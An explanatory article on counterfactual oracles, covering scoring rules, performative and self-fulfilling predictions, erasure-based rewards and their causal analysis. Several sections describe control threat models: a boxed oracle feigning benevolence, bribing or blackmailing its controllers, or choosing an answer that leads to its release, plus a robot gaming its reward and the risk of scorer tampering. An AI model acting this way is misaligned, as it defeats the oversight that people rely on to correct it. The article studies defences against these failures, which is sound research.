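# Counterfactual oracles: scoring an AI's answers against what would have happened otherwise

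## Question-answering AI and answers that change the outcome

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. An overseer, the person or process in charge of it, asks a question, acts on the answer and scores it. Researchers hope to get useful work out of an AI that may be far more capable than its users without giving it direct control over anything. One design, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, because an ordinary oracle's answers can change the outcomes they are scored against.

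The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for a question-answering AI, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human-level intelligence, and they expected a system well past that level to have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had turned out to be harder than expected. An oracle seems to avoid part of it, since a mistaken goal should do less damage in a system that can only answer questions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, add that designers can build a question-answering system without long-term goals. Each episode consists of one question, its answer and its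 score, and the system's goal can be limited to that episode.

The obvious precaution is confinement, often called boxing, in which engineers cut the system off from the outside world except for a single output channel. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that even if the engineers do this perfectly, the AI can still affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently skilled system might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its controllers, or give answers that indirectly lead to its release. They mention informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These experiments are weak evidence and involved people rather than machines, but they are a reason not to treat a text channel as harmless. The engineers can't close the channel either, because an oracle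 is useless if its answers never reach anybody.

### Scores that reward honesty

An oracle also needs some incentive to answer well. For forecasts the standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading forecasts under which an honest forecast has the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. A well-known example is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. Let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that the forecaster reports. The score is

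−(y − p)²

so that 0 is the best possible result and everything else is negative.

Suppose the forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it loses 0.09 when rain comes and 0.49 when rain stays away, for an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives −0.25, and so does reporting 0.5. Claiming certainty gives −0.30. For any belief q the algebra comes out as

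expected score = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only p. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so p doesn't affect it. The first term is zero exactly when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, so the theory applies beyond hypothetical oracles.

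All of this depends on q staying fixed while the forecaster chooses p. In a 1956 paper, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Most later work on scoring rules has kept this assumption, usually without comment.

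### When the forecast moves the outcome

The assumption that a forecast doesn't affect its outcome is safe for rain but often fails for forecasts about people. A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one.

A prediction can make itself come true or make itself wrong. Everitt and colleagues imagine a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong. When a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic there becomes heavy.

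The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts generally could not be right. A forecaster who foresees the public's reaction can adjust the forecast, but the public then reacts to the adjusted forecast, which calls for another adjustment, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, found a way out of this regress by looking for a self-consistent answer, meaning one that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. If f(p) is the probability of the event once the forecaster announces p, a self-consistent answer is a p for which f(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

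The 1954 result is that a self-consistent answer exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof is short when the forecast is a single probability. f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast and the outcome agree.

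If f has a jump, a correct forecast may not exist. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a wave exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above one half is followed by no wave and any other forecast by a certain one. Even where f is continuous, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) stresses that the forecaster would have to know f, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast might exist without anyone ever finding it.

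*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes much of that difficulty. It proves that by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes, a forecaster can efficiently learn to match outcomes on average, without a continuity assumption, provided it may randomise its forecasts. It also proves that such forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. For example, if announcing 50 per cent turns an event into a coin toss, that forecast is perfectly self-consistent, but it is a poor choice if another announcement would have made the event nearly certain.

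### Several true answers and one best score

The existence proof leaves open how many self-consistent answers there are. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast, and the probability of a run after the announcement p is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

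Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true, in that each produces exactly the risk it states. Under the quadratic score, replacing the fixed belief q with f(p) gives an expected score of −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)). The second term is a penalty that now depends on the forecast, so the forecaster can shrink it by pushing the probability of the outcome towards 0 or 1. The calculation for this bank is as follows.

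| Announced probability of a run | Probability after the announcement | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent get the same score, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The score does not account for the difference this makes to depositors. An oracle that maximised this score would announce that a run is certain, because that announcement scores highest. The announcement exaggerates the probability of a run, but it also makes a run almost certain.

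The function is a toy, so its exact numbers matter little, but the pattern is general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent answer in which some other answer scores better. Under fairly mild smoothness conditions, a best-scoring answer that stops short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each, and the best-scoring answer missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. Choosing a better scoring rule helps only a little. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the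 error arbitrarily small.

A predictor can lower its error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the world as it stands, and steering means moving the world to a state where the predictions are more accurate. An ordinary accuracy score rewards both without distinguishing between them.

### The pessimistic model

The bank forecaster influences the outcome with a statement that is at least roughly true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a worse case. In their model, the oracle receives a question and must choose one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode normally, with an ordinary reward. At least one output, which they label e, eventually leads to the oracle's release, and release brings the highest possible reward, strictly more than any other output brings. A system that maximises reward picks e, whatever the question was and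 whether or not e is a true answer to it.

The model is deliberately pessimistic, though Armstrong and O'Rourke do not argue that every oracle has such an answer available. They reason that nobody knows how capable these systems will become or how easily their answers could manipulate people, and that a design that is safe against an arbitrarily clever oracle is also safe against a weaker one. This seems a sound way to test a design. It is much weaker as a forecast of how real systems will behave, because the model assumes a system that cares about reward and would gain by escaping, and whether training produces such a system is an empirical question.

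Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming an escape route. In their causal diagram, the answer affects the state of the world because people read it, and the state of the world affects the reward because the overseer checks the answer against events. The system therefore has both the means and an incentive to influence the world. Removing either link is enough to break this causal chain, and the counterfactual oracle does so by hiding the answer whenever the score counts.

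There are two worries here, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. The first, in the pessimistic model, is manipulation, where the oracle selects an answer for what it will make the reader do, and the answer may well be false. An overseer who could force the oracle to be honest would at least rule out the lies. The second worry is that even an honest oracle can determine the outcome by choosing which answer to give. Announcing either 10 or 90 per cent for the bank would make that answer true, so honesty doesn't settle which one the oracle should give, and its choice determines what happens to the bank.

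Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, focuses on this second worry. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 come true, and 0.8 also works, though only precariously. The oracle's choice of number therefore affects the founder's future, and her question gives no basis for that choice. Heitzig accepts that an oracle will influence people, since they consult it in order to be influenced by what they learn, but he objects to its discretion over which answer to give, which a capable system could use to bring about outcomes that suit it. Armstrong and O'Rourke would rather remove the oracle's incentive to influence anyone. The disagreement is partly about what an oracle is for, and it affects which designs look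 like solutions.

### Forecasts already in use

Much weaker systems than these already change what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls predictions performative whenever they concern people. That is probably too strong, since a forecast nobody sees changes nothing, but it is reasonable for forecasts that somebody uses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) works through three cases. A navigation system sends the crowd leaving a concert down the fastest route, which then jams. A bank's model rates an applicant as a high risk, so the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely; other applicants rearrange their finances to suit the model. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can give them extra help.

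These models mostly fit patterns in past data and need not be designed to make their forecasts come true, but the forecasts still affect outcomes. Schools use dropout forecasts in order to change what happens, which makes the forecasts hard to score. When a student whom the model marked as likely to drop out graduates, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the help may have worked.

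## Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

A school district could check its dropout forecasts by choosing some pupils at random, hiding their forecasts from every teacher and waiting to see who graduated. Those forecasts could not have changed the outcome. The overseer of a counterfactual oracle also hides a small random share of the oracle's answers, and only those hidden answers can earn the oracle any reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that this rule gives an oracle a reason to be accurate and no reason to manipulate its readers, however capable it is.

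### One episode in order

The overseer first asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle's answer, o, goes into a sealed store where nobody can see it. A random draw follows, which Everitt and colleagues describe as flipping a suitably biased coin.

The draw usually allows people to read the answer. When it does, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, ending its episode, before anyone reads what it wrote. People may then trade on the answer, publish it or ignore it, but they can't change the reward because it is already final.

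With some small probability, the draw instead produces an erasure event, written E, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records o, waits three months, takes the share price from a source the designers fixed in advance, and computes a score from the two numbers. The oracle receives that score as its reward, and the episode ends.

The oracle must be shut down before anyone reads its answer, because if it were still collecting reward while people read, it could gain reward from what they did next. It must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knew that people were going to read a particular answer, every possible answer would earn it the same zero reward, and it would have no more reason to tell the truth than to write something harmful. Since it can't know, it can do well only by treating every answer as one that might be scored. All of this depends on the substantial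 assumption that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer.

### The reward and the best answer

Let I_E equal 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule. When F is a number and not a yes-or-no event, a proper rule is one whose expected value is highest if the oracle reports the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke obtain such rules from any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards throughout:

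S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

The right-hand side is the height at F of the tangent to the graph of g at o. If F has mean m, the expected score is the height of that tangent at m. A tangent to an upward-curving graph lies below the graph everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected score never exceeds g(m) and equals it only when o = m. Taking g(o) = o² gives 2oF − o², which is −(F − o)² plus F², a term that doesn't depend on the answer.

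Now put the random draw back in. The oracle's expected reward for an answer o is

P(E) × [expected S(F, o), given E and o] + (1 − P(E)) × 0.

In an erased episode nobody has read o, so o cannot affect F. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible o. Write m for this fixed number. Under the quadratic rule the expected reward becomes

P(E) × [m² − (o − m)²]

and the oracle maximises it by setting o = m = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression. Making erasure rarer therefore shrinks the reward but leaves the best answer where it was.

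The oracle now gains nothing by giving the escape answer e from the pessimistic model. If people read e, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. If the draw erases e, nobody can act on it, and the scorer grades it as a forecast, presumably a poor one.

The derivation also resolves two problems with self-consistent answers, because E(F | E) is a single number that does not depend on the answer. In the Covid example, where no public forecast can be correct, a counterfactual oracle still has a definite answer. If nobody reads its forecast, the forecast can't trigger distancing and the wave comes, so the oracle predicts a wave. Officials who read this will impose distancing and prevent the wave, which makes the forecast wrong about the actual world but useful. Holtman (2021) makes the general point in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks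 want predictions that turn into self-negating prophecies. The bank example had the opposite problem, too many correct forecasts. A counterfactual oracle would report the risk of a run when its own forecast goes unpublished, and that risk has only one value.

### Acting as if nobody will read the answer

The oracle may know that people read almost everything it writes. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use a coin to explain why this knowledge doesn't change its answers. An agent that is convinced the coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that has accurate beliefs about the coin but receives the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because its bets affect its reward only when the coin lands tails. They call this effective disbelief, meaning that the second agent behaves as if heads were impossible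 without believing anything false.

For the oracle, "heads" is the event that people read the answer. An agent that thought this impossible would discard all the futures in which it happens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling divides every option's expected reward by the same number, P(E), the probability that nobody reads the answer, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Any fixed reward for read episodes would therefore work as well as zero.

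The divisor stays the same only if the agent cannot influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such events unriggable, and their running example shows what happens when the agent can influence the event. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns reward for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. It also loses reward for wristband mistakes, but a human checks the ID of only one customer in a hundred. The robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, since the extra drinks earn far more reward than the rare penalties take away.

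One of their remedies closely resembles erasure. The designers change the reward so that a drink counts only if the customer was among the one per cent checked at random, with a gain if the ID was valid and a loss if it was not. Giving a customer a wristband no longer makes it rewarding to serve them, and the robot's best policy is to give wristbands and drinks to exactly the customers it believes are adults. Another remedy refers directly to a counterfactual. The reward for serving a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which the robot cannot change by handing out wristbands freely. In both cases the designers disconnect the reward from something the robot could manipulate, and they can do so without understanding the rest of the reward in detail.

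The oracle's reward formula is slightly older than these two papers. In *AI safety*, a set of slides from 2016, Armstrong described a "scoring oracle" that outputs an estimate M of a quantity U and receives (2MU − M²) × I_E, which is the rule above with g(o) = o². The slides were for the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Berkeley that May and June. On another slide, Armstrong multiplied the reward by a second indicator, I_X, for an event X. This oracle earns reward only if erasure and X both occur, so its best answer is the expected value of U given both. A draft paper from the same year called the design a "counterfactually unread agent".

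### More than one number at a time

A single erasure event can cover a whole list of questions. The reward is then

R = I_E × [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)].

Because nobody reads the answers in an erased episode, the answer to one question cannot affect the outcome of another. Each answer appears in only one term of the sum, so the oracle maximises the total by getting each answer right separately. The argument does not limit how much the oracle may write, although Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the kinds of question it can take and the use of several oracles side by side.

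An overseer may also want to know which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Here the oracle names an outcome x together with a probability o, and the scorer treats "the outcome is x" as the event to grade:

R = I_E × S(I_{X=x}, o)

where I_{X=x} is 1 if x happens and 0 otherwise. Whatever x the oracle names, it does best to report that outcome's true probability in an erased episode, and its expected score is then g(o). If g is an increasing function, a higher probability brings a higher expected score, so the oracle names the likeliest outcome.

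An election shows why the condition on g is needed. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent if nobody reads the forecast. With g(o) = o², an honest report on the favourite has an expected score of 0.25, against 0.09 and 0.04 for the other two. The ordinary quadratic score −(I − o)² gives −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the oracle would score higher by reporting on the weakest candidate. It could even get a perfect score by naming someone who isn't standing and giving that person a probability of zero. The two rules differ only by the square of the quantity forecast. That difference was harmless when the overseer chose the quantity, but it matters here because the oracle chooses it.

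### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the training procedure on a small artificial problem. They invented 26 companies, numbered from 1 to 26, and trained a network to predict their profits. If nobody sees the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so that the profits run from 25 down to 0. If the prediction becomes public, investors and customers respond to it, and the company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of what the oracle predicted. With u for the unread profit and p for the prediction,

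profit after publication = 0.7u + 0.6p.

The network was very simple, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for the company in question. It learned only from erased episodes, since the other episodes gave it no feedback.

The average squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but levelled off well above zero in read episodes. Company 20, for example, makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the prediction, and the trained oracle correctly predicts 6 for that case. If people read that prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low. The self-consistent answer, which would be exactly right if people read it, is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

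| Profit if unread, and the oracle's answer | Profit once people read that answer | Self-consistent answer | Squared error when read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 | 56.25 |
| 12 | 15.6 | 21 | 12.96 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same arithmetic gives the level at which the second error curve should settle. A perfectly trained oracle predicts u, the company makes 1.3u, and the squared error is (0.3u)² = 0.09u². The squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 25 add up to 5,525, so their average over the 26 companies is 212.5. If the overseer asks about every company equally often, the remaining error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1, a typical miss of about 4.4. More training cannot reduce it, because the reward only trains the network to predict u, which it already does.

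Suppose the same network learned from public outcomes and started by predicting a profit of 6 for company 20. The profit turns out to be 7.8, so the network raises its prediction to 7.8. That raises the profit to 8.88, and predicting 8.88 raises it to about 9.53. The process converges on 10.5, where the error after publication is zero and the company earns 75 per cent more than it would have without a forecast. Ordinary error correction produces this result without any planning by the network, because the outcomes it learns from already include the effects of its own predictions.

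The counterfactual oracle also changes the company's profit, from 6 to 7.8. Its answers still affect the world, but the design keeps those effects out of the oracle's reward, so it has no reason to prefer an answer for its effects.

The experiment supports the claim about accuracy fairly well, but only in a setting where the correct result is obvious in advance. It offers hardly any evidence about manipulation, so the case for safety still depends on the derivation. The network could output only a number, and it had neither a way to escape nor the ability to look for one.

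Heitzig raises an objection that applies to the gap between 6 and 7.8. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, and knew it when asking the question. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the oracle has described the wrong world. The objection is correct about the 6, and more data won't fix the error. How much the error matters depends on the question. An investor who wants the exact profit gets a figure that is too low, but one who only wants to know which companies are strongest gets the right order, because publication multiplies every profit by the same 1.3. An official who asks about a preventable epidemic does want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

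### Which arrow each mode removes

Everitt and colleagues redraw the design as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, the decision is the answer. Arrows run from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward. The question and the answer also each have an arrow directly to the reward.

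A system has an intervention incentive for a variable if it could get a strictly higher expected reward by controlling that variable as well as its own decision. A theorem shows how to find such incentives from the diagram: remove any information that is useless for the decision, then look for a chain of arrows from the variable to the reward. If there is no chain, no choice of numbers can produce an incentive. If there is a chain, some choice of numbers does, but the numbers that hold in practice may not, so the test is better at ruling out an incentive than at proving that one exists.

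The coin flip gives the system two modes, and each mode lacks something that the ordinary system has.

| Arrow | Ordinary system | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| From answer to world state | present | present | absent |
| From world state to reward | present | absent | present |
| From answer to reward | present | absent | present |
| From question to reward | present | absent | present |

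In read mode the reward is always 0, so nothing can influence it. The answer still affects the world, but the system gains nothing by that. In reward mode a machine compares the answer with the truth and awards 1 or −1. The system would benefit from controlling the world, but it can't do so through its answer because nobody reads it. Everitt and colleagues summarise the result by saying that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

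Reward mode seems more fragile than read mode. The oracle still has its full incentive to earn reward, and the only protection is keeping the answer secret until the outcome is known. If a technician looks into the store, or the answer leaks in some other way, the answer can influence the outcome used to score it. A comparable failure in read mode would require something to change a reward that is already fixed.

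*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network to show the design in a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy, which alone determines the reward. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, so the theorem rules out any incentive to influence the actual world, including through self-fulfilling prophecies.

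The twin network shows what the oracle maximises, and the coin flip is a practical way to train it. Each episode happens only once, so no overseer can both read an answer and observe what would have happened without reading it. Erasing a random sample of answers gets around this. Because chance alone decides which answers are erased, the episodes with erased answers are a fair guide to what would have happened in the other episodes if nobody had read the answers.

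### Erasure as the selection of training data

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains the design in terms familiar to machine learning engineers. In supervised learning, a system sees an input, produces an output and adjusts itself according to the distance between the output and a label, which is the correct answer. On this reading, the question is the input, the real outcome is the label, and erasure means that the current episode has become a training example.

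Wei Dai's post sets requirements that ordinary supervised learning does not usually guarantee. The oracle's output must not influence the process that produces the label, so it has to stay in a protected system until the loss is computed. People may look at the question while they prepare the label, but not at the oracle's answer. Training also continues while the system is in use, so that the oracle can adapt when the world or the questions change, although it may do badly while adapting. The training episodes are chosen at random from the episodes in which people use the system.

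That last requirement comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who describes the same idea under another name in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Engineers normally train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it. This can fail if the world changes after the examples are collected, or if the system has learned a pattern that held only in the training data. Christiano instead proposes deciding whether an episode will count as training data only after the system has responded to it. If the system cannot predict the selection, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases it meets in use, so a system that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. Christiano considers this overkill for most present purposes and doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographic random number generator to choose their training data.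 The idea is valuable because it shows that extreme cases have a very robust solution that takes fairly few resources.

The guarantee covers the answers a system gives, not how accurate they turn out to be. In the experiment with 26 companies, the network made the same predictions whether or not anyone was going to read them, as Christiano's argument requires, and all the remaining error came from the public's reaction. The guarantee also concerns the rate of bad answers rather than any single answer. If 2 per cent of a system's answers are bad, about 2 per cent of the erased answers will be bad too, and the overseer can find this out at leisure. Random selection removes the oracle's reason to produce a disastrous answer, but it is unlikely to catch one that appears by accident. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, the chance that people will read the disastrous one is 99 per cent.

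Wei Dai's translation makes the proposal easier to build because it needs only a training loop with an unusual rule for choosing examples, not a reward-seeking agent. But it shifts some of the difficulty to controlling what training produces. Wei Dai first claimed in the post that secure, automatic scoring would make it impossible to tamper with the score, but withdrew the claim after a discussion with other researchers. Training might produce a system that pursues the computed score itself, or one that considers outcomes beyond the current episode.

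### Prediction without a reward

Christiano had also asked whether the design needed a utility function, or whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replies that such a system is enough. The system receives a series of observations and must predict the next one. On some occasions an erasure hides the prediction from everybody, and the system's record for that occasion contains a special marker, e. The system must always give the best prediction of the next observation on the assumption that e comes next in the record, even on the many occasions when it does not.

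The setup has to satisfy one condition. Let h be the history so far, x the next observation, and p and p′ any two predictions. Then

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′).

Once erasure has happened, the prediction's content doesn't affect what happens next. The reward version relies on the same independence, and any leak of information would break it. If the system has no explicit marker but has a causal model of the world, it can choose the prediction that fits best given that erasure occurs.

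Armstrong thinks this system is easier to understand than an ordinary predictor whose outputs people read. An ordinary predictor has to find a self-consistent prediction, and the overseer can't tell what that will be without knowing a great deal about how the world reacts. The counterfactual prediction describes what would have been observed if nobody had seen it, so it doesn't depend on how people react to it.

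An overseer can also run the system with and without the assumption of erasure and compare the two predictions. The gap between them indicates how much a prediction's accuracy might depend on its own influence. For company 20 the predictions would be 6 and 10.5, so the overseer would see that publication matters a great deal. For tomorrow's rainfall they would be the same. The comparison takes little effort, but it requires the system to produce the self-confirming prediction that the design was meant to avoid, so an overseer who used it would be wise to have a machine report only the size of the gap.

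### Erasure only inside the model

Every version so far gives up some real answers. Holtman proposes to keep them all by moving the erasure into the system's own model of the world. The proposal distinguishes a learning world from a planning world, which descriptions of AI systems usually treat as one. The learning world is the real environment, where the system gathers observations and learns to predict what follows from what. The planning world is a model the system builds from those predictions to choose an action. Engineers normally try to make the planning world as accurate as they can, but Holtman deliberately makes it wrong in one respect.

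The oracle's only action is to display a text on a screen. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever text the oracle selects. The oracle predicts how the world would develop after a blank screen and scores each candidate answer against that prediction. It then displays the highest-scoring answer on the real screen, where people can read it. A manipulative text has no advantage in this calculation, since nobody in the planning world sees it. Holtman uses the same method for an emergency stop button. Pressing the button in the planning world does nothing, so the system has no direct reason to prevent people from pressing the real one.

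The drawback is that an oracle that always displays its answer never observes what happens when people see a blank screen, so it has to predict that case by extrapolating. Holtman points out that the random erasures in the original design solve this problem. They work like the exploratory actions of many learning systems, which occasionally try something other than their preferred choice to find out what happens. In the 2017 design, erasure both removes the incentive to manipulate and supplies data on what happens when nobody reads the answer, while Holtman's version needs it only for the data.

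A more sophisticated learning system might manage without it. The overseer asks different questions at different times, so the record contains many occasions when people received an answer to some other question. Those people learned no more about the current question than they would have from a blank screen, so their behaviour shows what happens when this answer is missing. The method should work well when the questions are largely unrelated, but it becomes less reliable when they overlap, because an answer about one bank may tell depositors a good deal about another. The approach also requires that engineers be able to open and edit the system's planning model, whereas the 2017 design needs only a random draw, a sealed store and a scorer.

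## What can be asked, and what the answers are worth

An overseer can ask only questions whose answers can be scored in erased episodes. The scorer has to compare the oracle's answer with a recorded outcome, so Armstrong and O'Rourke admit only questions that the overseer can specify fully in advance. For example, the overseer can ask for a company's share price on a given date, but not whether the company is well run, because no source publishes that answer. The overseer could instead ask how three named analysts will rate the company's managers out of ten, and have the analysts decide without seeing the oracle's answer. The oracle would then be predicting the analysts' opinions, so its answer could be no better than their judgement.

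Questions about actions require more from the overseer. Armstrong and O'Rourke take the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if the overseer tests the treatment whenever the draw erases the answer. Suppose a hospital asks about 100 treatments and erases 1 per cent of the answers. It reads about 99 forecasts and runs about one trial, but it must be prepared to run any of the 100. If it refused to test some of them and the scorer recorded "no benefit" by default, the oracle would score best by predicting no benefit for those treatments, however good they were. The hospital therefore can't get a useful answer about a treatment it considers unethical to try.

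### The price of erasure

The oracle learns only from erased episodes, so it learns slowly if erasure is rare. If the draw erases a share ε of the answers, the overseer needs about k/ε questions to collect k scores.

| Share of answers erased | Questions needed for 1,000 scores | Time needed at 100 questions a day | Chance of no score in the first 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 days | 0.003% |
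| 1% | 100,000 | 2.7 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 27 years | 90% |

The results of the experiment with 26 companies don't show how many questions this training would take, because Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the network's error against the number of erased episodes. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, every 500 episodes on their graph would take about 50,000 questions. An overseer could save much of this time by first training the oracle on records from before anyone had an oracle to consult, then using erased episodes to keep it up to date.

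A higher erasure rate speeds up learning but withholds more answers, and some of them will be urgent. If a warning would save 1,000 lives, a 1 per cent chance of erasing it means ten more deaths on average. The overseer can set a lower rate for urgent questions without changing the best answer, but the oracle is then scored least often on the questions where mistakes matter most.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a close parallel in medicine. A risk score estimates a patient's chance of illness from facts such as age and blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, fewer of those patients fall ill, and a new score fitted to the resulting records underestimates the risk. The paper proposes a holdout set, a random group of patients who receive no score and whose records alone train the next version. Its main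 example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to prescribe it only to women whose chance of developing the condition is high enough. Women in the holdout set would get the best ordinary care without a score, and more of them would develop pre-eclampsia than if they had been scored.

The holdout set can be too small as well as too large. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, going without a score causes each held-out patient one unit of harm, and errors in a score trained on n held-out patients cause each of the others 4/n units. Holding out 50 patients causes about 850 units of harm in total, mostly through errors in the score. Holding out 1,000 causes about 1,040, mostly because those patients have no score. Total harm is lowest, at about 400 units, when about 200 patients are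 held out.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a holdout strategy can keep the total harm to N people from growing faster than N^(2/3). At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large has 100 times the harm, or a tenth as much per person. A score that stays slightly biased harms patients throughout the population, so the total harm grows in proportion to N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that refusing to hold anyone out is often less ethical. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine the practice in more detail, including informed consent and justice. Justice is a serious difficulty because patients in the holdout set are disadvantaged mainly for the benefit of later patients.

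Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set. Doctors may have left them untreated because their scores were low, so they are not a fair sample. For the same reason, an overseer can't replace erased answers with answers that people ignored.

### An epidemic warning and a sales forecast

As in the Covid example, a counterfactual warning can be useful even though acting on it prevents the outcome it forecasts. Suppose that 5,000 people will need hospital treatment next month if officials hear no warning, and 800 if they hear one and act on it. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 5,000, and the officials need that number to decide whether new measures are worth taking.

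A self-consistent forecast can be worse for this purpose. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it, and a doctor who treats more strongly when the score is higher. A score of 30 per cent might be self-consistent, because it prompts a mild treatment that brings the risk down to 30 per cent. The score is then accurate, but it leaves the patient at a higher risk than necessary, because a score of 50 per cent would have prompted stronger treatment.

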